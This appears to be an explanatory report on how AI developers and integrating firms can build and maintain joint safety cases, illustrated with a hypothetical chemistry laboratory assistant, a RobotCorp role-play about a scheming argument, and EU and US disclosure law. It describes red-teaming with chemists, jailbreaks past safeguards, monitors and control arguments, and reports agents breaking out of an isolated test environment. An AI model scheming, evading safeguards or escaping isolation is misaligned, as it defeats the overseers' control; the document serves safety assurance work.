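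Because safeguards weaken as attackers learn, the developer would have to keep testing after release and tell the integrator promptly about serious failures. It must also detect and repair a failure before an attacker has time to exploit it. If a trained chemist could do that in a week, a promise to respond within a month would be useless to the laboratory.

The integrator should also have at least one safeguard that is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the developer's. One example is the guard that checks registry numbers against an approved list, because a prompt that gets past the model and its filter should not change the result of that check. A second language model might catch a toxic agent made entirely from approved substances, which the list would miss, but it would be more likely than the list to miss what the first model misses.

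## How the module connects to the argument for the deployed system

Even if the developer has tested its safeguards with trained chemists and has a sound argument that they work, the laboratory firm still has to show that this argument applies to the assistant it sells. The firm needs a way to connect the developer's module to its own safety case, and to notice when the two no longer fit.

### Matching the claim one module offers to the claim another needs

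*Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) develops a method for aircraft in which many applications share the same computers. Engineers wanted to replace one application without writing a new safety case for the whole aircraft.

Kelly asks each module's author to publish the module's claims, its evidence and all the conditions on its argument, including those that appear deep inside the argument. An undeclared condition can be disastrous when somebody reuses a component. His example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up soon after launch in 1996 because its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed.

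To join two modules, an engineer looks for a claim that one needs and the other offers. The engineer then checks that the conditions and evidence in the two modules are consistent, and that anything one module cites from the other exists there. The contract records the result by naming the modules, pairing up the claims, and listing the conditions and evidence the engineer judged consistent. Someone can later rewrite one module without changing the other, provided the new version still meets the contract.

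Kelly concedes that the consistency check is hard to carry out. Some conflicts are obvious, as when one module assumes a temperature of 10 to 20°C and the other 20 to 30°C. Others appear only in the details of the evidence. For example, the developer's red-team results may assume that every word the model reads came from the user, while the firm's design shows that some of the text comes from the laboratory's protocols.

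Kelly also recommends that an author who needs support from another module state the required outcome, not how to achieve it, and require the minimum acceptable rather than the ideal. The laboratory firm should therefore require that employees be unable to get a workable route to a toxic agent, without specifying a filter. It could then switch to another developer that achieved the same result by a different method. For this situation, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's standard for GSN has a symbol marking a claim that needs support from a contract the author has not yet named. In the contract, an author can argue that the developer's claim supports the firm's even though the wording differs.

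The argument for the whole system can fail even if each module is sound. Kelly wants separate modules on how the components affect one another, and Bate and Kelly (2003) add that modular arguments need a system whose designers deliberately kept its parts independent. On an aircraft, the operating system can stop one program from overwriting another's memory. A language model has no comparable barrier between its instructions, the user's question and the retrieved protocol, because it processes them as one stretch of text.

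Interference can also travel along an intended connection. Kelly, drawing on a European railway standard, gives the example of a faulty processor that disrupts its neighbours by "babbling" over a shared data link. Similarly, a retrieved protocol could change what the model will explain, even though the link to the protocols works as the firm intended.

### Components that come with conditions

Suppliers in other industries already sell safety-related components before they know exactly where customers will use them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points to three standards that deal with this.

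| Standard | Field | What the supplier provides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Assumptions of use for a "safety element out of context" |
| IEC 61508 | Electrical and electronic safety systems in general | A safety manual |
| EN 50129 | Railway signalling | Safety application conditions |

Under ISO 26262, for example, a supplier can develop a brake sensor before anyone has chosen the car. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, such as the temperature near the wheel, and the car maker checks each assumption. If one is false, the car maker has to change the design or show that the difference doesn't matter.

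McDermid and colleagues doubt that this works well. Their experience with the electric motor suggested that a supplier who doesn't know how its product will be used has to analyse every possible use, which is harder than analysing a real design.

This objection is strongest against a supplier that assumes very little about its customers. Kelly favours assuming little, because a power adaptor that works from 110 to 250 volts suits more people than one with a narrower range. But testing a wide range takes little effort for an adaptor and a great deal for a general-purpose model. If customers can add any combination of their own instructions, documents, tools, memory and further training, there are 32 (2⁵) kinds of product, and the documents could contain anything.

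A developer could instead test perhaps five standard configurations and publish the conditions for each. The laboratory firm would choose the configuration closest to its own product and argue about the differences. This answers much of the objection, because a supplier that states its assumptions of use doesn't have to analyse uses outside them. Customers with unusual products would have to pay for their own tests or do without the developer's claim.

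### A borrowed argument at an imaginary robot maker

Barrett and colleagues also report a 12-week role-play in which people tried to reuse a developer's argument. A team of four acted for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wanted the company to use a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. The team was mainly testing a method for showing that decision-makers understand a safety case. As part of this, it examined whether RobotCorp could rely on Google DeepMind's argument that the model was incapable of causing severe harm by scheming.

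Google DeepMind's argument did not fit RobotCorp's needs because it was about Google DeepMind's internal use of the model, where the company could assume certain oversight. RobotCorp would be getting the model without that oversight. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that the argument was a control argument, although Google DeepMind had presented it as an inability argument.

The two companies also set very different limits on harm. Reviewers had interpreted Google DeepMind's undefined "severe harm" as a loss of more than $1 billion. RobotCorp set its limit at $10 million and counted any death as unacceptable. Even a perfect argument that the model couldn't cause a billion-dollar loss would not have ruled out a $500 million loss for RobotCorp.

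The argument also had unresolved defeaters, some of which Google DeepMind had identified itself. For example, the test tasks were less realistic than actual work, and the human results used for comparison were noisy. Of the 18 defeaters that the team listed for RobotCorp's draft safety case, 11 applied to the inherited part. The team also examined four simplifications in the inherited argument, such as assuming that oversight that works on human employees works equally well on an AI, and could not justify relying on any of them.

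The narrow claim and the high limit don't reflect badly on Google DeepMind, because it wrote the argument for its own use. The defeaters are a more serious criticism because they would weaken the argument even for that use.

#### A smaller decision and a claim that expires

At first the team meant to decide whether everyone at RobotCorp could use the agent. It then considered only the product developers, but it still had no evidence that the necessary new controls would work. So it changed the question again, and the head of product development would decide only whether to pay for more work on controls and evidence. RobotCorp would decide about deployment later. Barrett and colleagues believe real companies often reframe decisions this way.

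The top claim of the draft safety case for eventual deployment is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The team divided this limit into 1 in 20,000 for harm that involves human malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming. If the risk stayed at the limit in every three-month period, the chance over a year would be about 1 in 2,500. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the team did not derive the 1 in 10,000 figure from anything.

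The claim covers updates during the three months, but only because any change to the model version, the software around it or its permissions requires a new evaluation. Until the changed agent passes, it can propose code but can't add it to RobotCorp's products.

#### What the trial left out

The trial provides little evidence about hazards like the toxic agent, because the team left human malice to a separate safety case outside the project. When the team compared its work with British guidance on insider threats, it noticed that this left out the risk that an AI might make a malicious employee more skilled or help an outsider get into the company's systems. Barrett and colleagues accept that in a real project, such an omission might mean the engineers had chosen the wrong risks to study.

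Dividing a risk budget by cause is also hard. An employee might obtain a poison both because he asked for it and because the model mislabelled a substance, so the causes would include malice and a mistake. RobotCorp's team would count this case under its dominant cause, but had not tested that rule on mixed cases.

A role-play about a fictional company can't show how often developers' arguments fail to fit their customers' products. It also isn't independent of earlier work, since Barrett had led the review of Google DeepMind's argument and Bloomfield had devised the method that the team was trying out. However, anyone can confirm the scope problem by comparing Google DeepMind's claim with what RobotCorp needed.

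#### What the researchers want developers to supply

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers give customers a safety justification for the model as a component. It would state the conditions under which the developer's claim holds and what the integrator must do. It would also describe how the model can fail and how likely each failure is, so that integrators don't have to work this out from the outside. It would include capability results, each tied to an exact configuration, that integrators could use to decide how capable an adversary their controls must withstand.

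This would supply much of what the BIG argument's link between modules lacks. Barrett and colleagues think an inability argument that makes no assumptions about oversight would be very useful to customers, but will probably no longer be possible for the most capable models. Customers could instead use an alignment argument, which claims that the model's good behaviour makes it safe in any setting, but Barrett and colleagues know of no developer that has made one for them. Customers therefore have to argue for their own controls, much as engineers who follow the dependability perspective would advise.

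### A contract for the laboratory assistant

To stay within its limit of one success in a thousand years, the laboratory firm needs an assistant that lets through no more than one serious attempt in 100. If the developer's safeguards stop nine attempts in ten and the firm's guard stops nine in ten of the rest, the two companies could agree on the following contract, whose figures are all invented.

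| Part of the contract | What the companies agree |
|---|---|
| Claim the firm needs | Of the people with an ordinary staff login who try to get a workable route to a listed substance, no more than one in 100 succeeds |
| Claim the developer offers | With the developer's safeguards on, no more than one trained chemist in ten gets such a route from the model within 20 hours |
| Definitions | Both companies use the same list of substances and the same test of whether a route is workable |
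| Configuration | One named version of the model and its safeguards, with the firm's instructions, the laboratory's stock list and protocols, and the calculator. No other tools and no further training |
| Assumptions of use | Only named staff can log in. The assistant retrieves only protocols that a supervisor has approved. It can write text but can't act |
| Integrator's duties | Keep the guard on and test it, limit the number of questions per login, and report to the developer every dangerous answer that reaches the guard |
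| Leftover hazards | Toxic substances missing from the list, attempts longer than 20 hours, help from a second model, and the wrong dilution |
| Triggers for review | A change to the configuration, a failed assumption, a jailbreak that the developer can't quickly repair, a serious incident, or three months since the last review |

The companies have to agree on what counts as an attempt. In this contract, an attempt is everything one person tries in up to 20 hours. If the developer had instead meant that one harmful question in ten gets a useful answer, the figure would look the same in a summary, but someone who asked 100 independent questions would almost certainly get at least one useful answer.

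#### Testing the guard on what the developer missed

To show that its guard is good enough, the firm needs to know how well the guard handles answers that have already got past the model and the developer's filters. Testing it on ordinary dangerous requests isn't enough, because answers that get past those defenses may be harder to catch. The developer's red team could save such answers, using harmless stand-ins for the listed substances, and the firm could run them through the guard.

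By the formula for a run of failures, the guard would have to stop 29 out of 29 answers to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses no more than one in ten. If one attempt in ten gets past the developer's safeguards, the red team needs about 290 attempts to collect those 29 answers. Each attempt could take up to 20 hours, so the total could reach 5,800 hours. A developer might be willing to do this for five standard configurations but is unlikely to do it for thousands of separate customers.

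Even this test makes the guard look better than it is, because the red team wasn't trying to get past it. Some of the chemists should also attack the finished assistant.

#### Assumptions and leftover hazards

Someone has to check each assumption while the assistant is in use. The firm can compare the list of logins with the laboratory's staff list every month. It must also test whether the assistant is cut off from other systems, because isolation can fail. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test broke out of their isolated environment and reached the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

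The firm's system argument has to address the leftover hazards. That argument already includes the wrong dilution, along with the calculator and the range check. For very long attempts, the firm could limit the number of questions per login so that a supervisor sees a pattern of odd requests before anyone has spent 20 hours on them. Neither company can stop an employee from combining the assistant's harmless answers with those of another model. The firm has to decide whether it can accept that risk and write down its reasons.

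### Adding a protocol database and an ordering tool

A year later, the firm adds two features. An outside database gives the assistant several hundred thousand published protocols in addition to the laboratory's own, and a new tool lets it order reagents from suppliers. Both features change the configuration and therefore trigger a review.

| Basis of the contract | With the protocol database | With the ordering tool |
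|---|---|---|
| Only named staff can log in | Still true | Still true |
| The assistant retrieves only approved protocols | False | Still true |
| The assistant can write text but can't act | Still true | False |
| The developer's safeguards stop nine attempts in ten | Unknown, because the red team did not have the database | Unknown until the red team tests the model with the tool |
| The guard stops nine in ten of the rest | Unknown for answers based on the new protocols | Does not cover orders |

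The developer's claim may no longer be true once the database is added, because the right protocol could make the model's answers more useful to a poisoner. If there were one serious attempt every ten years and the safeguards now stopped only seven attempts in ten, the firm should expect 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.003 successes a year, or about one every 330 years. That is three times the rate it was willing to tolerate, even if the guard worked as well as before.

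The developer's claim about what people can learn from the model may well still be true once the ordering tool is added. But the firm had relied on locked cupboards to make a dangerous answer harder to use, and an employee could now have the reagents delivered. The guard would not check these orders, because it only checks procedures before the assistant displays them. The tool also creates a new accident hazard, since a misplaced decimal point could bring 83 litres of concentrated acid to a laboratory that wanted 8.3.

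The two features are more dangerous together, because a user could find a procedure and order the materials for it in one conversation. A team that reviewed only the database or only the tool would not notice this. The firm needs an argument about the combination, as Kelly recommends for aircraft applications that share a computer.

#### How far each change spreads

Kelly sorts changes by how much of the safety case they affect, using a scheme borrowed from software engineering. Redesigning the login page is a local change because the firm has to revise only one module. The database change is non-local because both companies have to revise their modules. Adding the ordering tool is close to what Kelly calls an architectural change, because much of the safety case was based on the assumption that the assistant could only write text.

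He also suggests listing likely changes before choosing the modules, and working out what each change would affect. A firm that sells software to chemists could easily have foreseen that they would want to order reagents. It might then have followed Kelly's advice about outcomes and written "no reagent reaches an employee without a supervisor's approval" instead of "it can't act". The firm could keep that assumption true by having the tool draft orders for a supervisor to approve, as long as supervisors read them.

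### Updates to the model

The developer can also break the contract by updating its model, even if the firm changes nothing. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* reports that many safety engineers struggle to keep their safety cases up to date, mainly because they lack a systematic way to examine how a change affects the argument. A contract helps by identifying which claims depend on the model version, but someone still has to repeat the tests.

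Another 5,800 hours of red teaming for every update would be impractical. The developer could rerun the saved attacks automatically and have a small team look for new weaknesses, since the saved attacks reveal only known ones. In the meantime, the firm could keep using the old version. If the developer had withdrawn it, the firm could follow RobotCorp's approach and restrict the assistant, perhaps to questions about routine solutions, until the new version passed.

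Urgent repairs need a different rule, because when the developer discovers a jailbreak, the firm wants it fixed without waiting for a review. The contract could let the developer tighten a filter immediately and require the firm to check afterwards that chemists still get correct answers, since a stricter filter may block more legitimate questions or pass them to an older model.

A review every three months is worthwhile even if neither company has changed anything, because attackers may have found a new method, or another company may have published a better model that an employee could use alongside the assistant.

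### A trial that would test the contract

Barrett and colleagues designed tests of whether a decision-maker understands a safety case. One is to plant an error and see whether the decision-maker finds it. They did not run these tests, but researchers could use the same idea to find out whether contracts work.

They could recruit 20 firms that have built real products on the same few models. Ten firms, chosen at random, would receive a contract like the one above, and the other ten would receive only the documents the developer normally publishes. Each firm would then consider the same 60 proposed product changes. Independent testers would already have established that 30 of these changes made a safety claim false and the other 30 were harmless.

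The researchers would count how many damaging changes each firm missed and how many harmless ones it sent for review. A firm that caught all 30 damaging changes would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses fewer than one in ten changes of this kind. The firms without contracts are essential to the trial because good engineers might spot most of the damaging changes anyway.

A second experiment would test the arithmetic by having red teams attack a finished assistant to see whether it let through no more than one attempt in 100. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take 299 failed attacks in a row, or about 6,000 hours at 20 hours per attempt. Even an assistant that let through only one attempt in 200 would have a 78 per cent chance of failing this test, so the researchers should plan for more attacks and allow a few successful ones. If the developer's safeguards and the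 firm's guard each worked as specified, but the assistant still let through clearly more than one attempt in 100, the contract would have left out some way in which the parts affect one another.

Some of the 60 changes should be of kinds that the contract's writers did not anticipate. Checking a change against a list of triggers is easy, but the engineers at Ariane would have needed to notice a condition that nobody had listed.

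## Who holds the evidence and who must hand it over

In the contract for the laboratory assistant, the developer's main contribution is the claim that no more than one trained chemist in ten gets a workable route past its safeguards. The laboratory firm can't produce this figure because it has no red team and can't see the developer's records. It has to decide whether to believe the developer, and that depends on how much of the evidence it can see.

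### What developers publish and what they keep

Developers publish system cards and risk reports with new models, but write them mainly for governments and the public. A typical system card covers the developer's own configurations of the model, not the one the firm rents, and ends with a judgement about catastrophic risk.

Most of the evidence also comes from the developers' own tests. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari reported in November 2026 that much of the testing stays inside companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, even as technology companies call for independent assessment. Outsiders do some testing too. In *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Whitehead (2026) describes a project that found large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing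 worst. Outside testers can learn a lot through a model's ordinary interface, but they can't see what other users have tried or how often the developer's filters missed something.

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. A description of a successful jailbreak would help the next attacker, and a record of a test on nerve agents may contain chemistry useful for making them. Sending a red team's transcripts to every customer could amount to publishing them, because a model can have thousands of customers. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) note in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that the number of organisations using a Microsoft service for adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by late that year.

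A developer can withhold the wording of a jailbreak and still report how many chemists tried, for how long, on which version of the model, and how many succeeded. These figures would help an attacker very little. Commercial secrecy is a poor excuse for withholding them, because customers need to know about bad results.

### What twelve companies have promised

The firm will need new evidence after every update, so what developers have promised to do also matters. An assessment first published in December 2025 scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0 per cent on a criterion that its framework didn't mention and 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The assessment weighted the criteria by importance and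 gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Several criteria are directly relevant to the firm's contract.

| Commitment | Highest score among the twelve companies |
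|---|---|
| A measurable limit on how often safeguards against misuse may fail | 10% |
| Proof that those safeguards are good enough | 25% |
| Outside verification of those safeguards | 25% |
| Openness about evaluation results | 77% (Anthropic) |
| External audits | 90% (G42) |
| Freedom for outside evaluators to write their reports without suppression | 0% |

The last row should worry an integrator most, because an outside evaluator is of little use to customers if the developer can suppress a bad report. The score for audits is also less reassuring than it looks, because Anthropic came second with 75 per cent even though it limited its audits to whether it had followed its own procedures, not whether the results were adequate.

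The assessment covered only the frameworks, not system cards or what the companies did. The scores therefore don't show how good a company's evidence to its customers is, or whether it keeps its promises. The organisation behind the assessment had helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall. Anthropic has since replaced the framework that was assessed.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found similar weaknesses in evidence up to June 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies using public material and a company survey. The institute found that several companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits.

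### Who receives what under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to share some information whether or not they have promised to. Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, the European Commission's guidelines set the threshold for such models at more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) used in training.

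Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 53*, the developer must prepare two sets of documents. The first covers how the developer trained and tested the model and includes its evaluation results. The developer provides this set on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The second set is for integrators, and must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own legal duties.

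The minimum list in Annex XII doesn't mention test results, though the laboratory firm might expect that second set to include them. In SpringLex's *Annex XII* (2024), the list starts with the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can be part of, the developer's acceptable use policies, and how the model interacts with other hardware and software. A developer could provide everything on the list without revealing whether the model can explain a dangerous synthesis. The firm would do better to rely on the general requirement and ask for test results in writing, since it can hardly understand the model's limitations without them.

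Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Their developers must test them, including by attacking them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. If "systemic risk" applied only to the most advanced models at any given time, these duties could lapse for an older version that the firm still used. Hacker and Holweg reject that reading in *The regulation of fine-tuning* because a model doesn't become less risky when a newer one appears.

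#### The model report

Developers can meet these duties by following the Code of Practice or, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by other methods. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as a process that developers must carry out before a release or significant update, and says it goes far beyond current industry practice.

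A developer that follows the Code sends the AI Office a model report before release. Of the documents the developer has to write, this is the most like a safety case, because it has to justify why the systemic risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The laboratory firm would like to see those conditions so that it could compare them with its own assistant. But the developer is only required to give the report to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary with sensitive details removed.

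Even the full report might not be enough for the firm. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is for developers of models with systemic risk and does not cover AI systems such as the assistant. Systemic risks are also large in scale, so a developer could write a good report without considering an employee who wants to poison one colleague.

| Document | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
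| Information for integrators (Annex XII) | Integrators | Disclosure, with no explicit requirement for test results |
| Technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Evidence |
| Model report | The AI Office, with a possible public summary | An argument and evidence |
| Serious incident report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Disclosure |
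| System card | Anyone | Whatever evidence the developer chooses to publish |

The *Transparency Chapter* of the Code (Oliver, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) provides a form that marks whether each item is for integrators, the AI Office or national authorities. The AI Office can't simply pass its copies on, because Article 53 makes documents obtained under it confidential, including any trade secrets (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Act doesn't require developers to send incident reports to integrators, so an integrator has to put that duty in its contract with the developer.

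#### High-risk systems

An integrator has stronger rights if its product is a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants. Suppliers of the system's components, including general-purpose models, must then agree with the integrator in writing what information and technical access it will get. The integrator must manage risks throughout the system's life, document how it does so, and judge that the remaining risks are acceptable, which is close to what a safety case contains.

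These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys. An assistant that answers chemists' questions probably isn't in either group, so the Act wouldn't require the laboratory firm to write a safety case or entitle it to a written agreement with the developer.

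### When the integrator becomes responsible for the model

Hacker and Holweg explain that a firm that builds a general-purpose model into a product becomes the provider of a system, not of the model, so Articles 53 to 55 don't apply to it. But the firm can take on the developer's duties in several ways. For example, they argue that a firm that puts its own name on a rented model should be responsible for it, but could avoid this by using an invented name. This rule is easy to follow, but branding a model gives the firm no new evidence about it.

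Modifying a model can also make a firm responsible for it. The Act is unclear about how much modification this takes, so the Commission set a threshold in guidelines of July 2025. A firm becomes the provider of a modified model if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP, that is

10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Very few firms will reach this threshold. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as training the original model. If computing is proportional to cost, that is less than 10²³ FLOP, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Yet most of the techniques in that research, not all of which were fine-tuning, raised test scores more than training with five times as much computing would have. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply, sometimes by accident.

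The Commission's threshold is simple and spares thousands of small firms from duties they could not meet, but the amount of computing used in training is a poor measure of risk. The laboratory firm may have made the developer's claim false by giving its assistant several hundred thousand published protocols, even though it did no training.

Hacker and Holweg would combine a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases a risk. They want the developer to test the original model under standard conditions and the integrator to test the adapted one in its actual setting. If only the adapted model misbehaves, they think it is reasonable to hold the integrator responsible, unless the developer failed to warn about a known limitation. In the protocol database case, that exception would apply if the developer knew its safeguards were weaker when users supplied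 long documents and didn't tell the firm.

#### Three questions for a firm that modifies a model

Williams and colleagues propose a test that depends less on computing:

- Do the regulations already cover the original model?
- If they do, has the firm knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way?
- If it has not, does it have any other reason to believe that the change could have made the risk unacceptable?

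Reasons to believe this might include a warning from the developer, a large improvement at tasks in dangerous fields, or heavy use of computing. If the answer to the first question and either of the others is yes, the firm would have to register with the authorities and show either that the modification does not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that the firm has taken effective measures against it.

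The firm could show this by demonstrating that the modification doesn't materially change the developer's safety case. This is sensible, but the firm can't do it without seeing the safety case. Williams and colleagues recognise that lawmakers may also have to make developers give such firms access to the relevant documents.

Under the third question, a firm could also benefit from ignorance, because if it never tests its protocol database, it may have no reason to believe that anything is wrong. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring a basic test whenever a firm adds documents or tools in a dangerous field. Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers, and regulate modifiers later if the evidence justified it. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of a modified model causing harm, though they note that it is hard to prove a modification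 was the cause.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can. An integrator can then at least see where evidence is missing.

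New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has similar requirements. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

Both laws require disclosure and some evidence in summary form, but neither requires a developer to argue that its model is acceptably safe. Neither law gives integrators a right to more evidence than the public gets. The EU's model report does contain an argument that the model is acceptably safe, but integrators have no right to see it.

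### Whether a reviewer can vouch for confidential evidence

A developer that can't show its evidence to the laboratory firm could show it to an independent reviewer. The reviewer would read the red team's transcripts, repeat some of the attacks, and write a short statement for customers covering the developer's claim, the configuration, the conditions and any remaining doubts. One reviewer could do this for all the developer's customers, and only a few people would learn how the jailbreaks worked.

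The reviewer would need the right to publish an unfavourable statement, which none of the twelve companies had promised to outside evaluators. The developer should not be able to switch to a more lenient reviewer after a bad result. The reviewer also has to examine the evidence itself, because an audit of procedures could confirm that the red team did its work but not that nine attempts in ten failed.

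Independent review can find problems. For instance, the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument about scheming noticed that it didn't define what counted as the model. But reviewers can share a developer's blind spots. If both assume attackers are novices, neither will think to recruit trained chemists. A reviewer also knows nothing about the laboratory, so the firm still has to check that its assistant meets the conditions in the statement.

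A statement is an adequate substitute for the evidence if a firm that reads only the statement makes the same decision it would make after reading all the evidence. Researchers could test this with engineers from a range of integrators. Each engineer would read a statement about a different claim and decide whether to rely on it, then read the full evidence under a strict confidentiality agreement and decide again. If none of 59 engineers changed their decision, researchers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of changed decisions is below 5 per cent.

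The researchers would also have to test whether the reviewers notice bad evidence, because an engineer might overlook the same faults. Before the reviewers saw the evidence, the researchers could plant serious faults in some of it, such as results from a different version of the model or dangerous answers that the testers had marked as harmless. If the reviewers found the faults but the engineers still changed their minds, the reviewers' statements would need more detail. If the reviewers missed many of the faults, integrators should not rely on those statements, because one reviewer's mistake could mislead every firm that rents the model.
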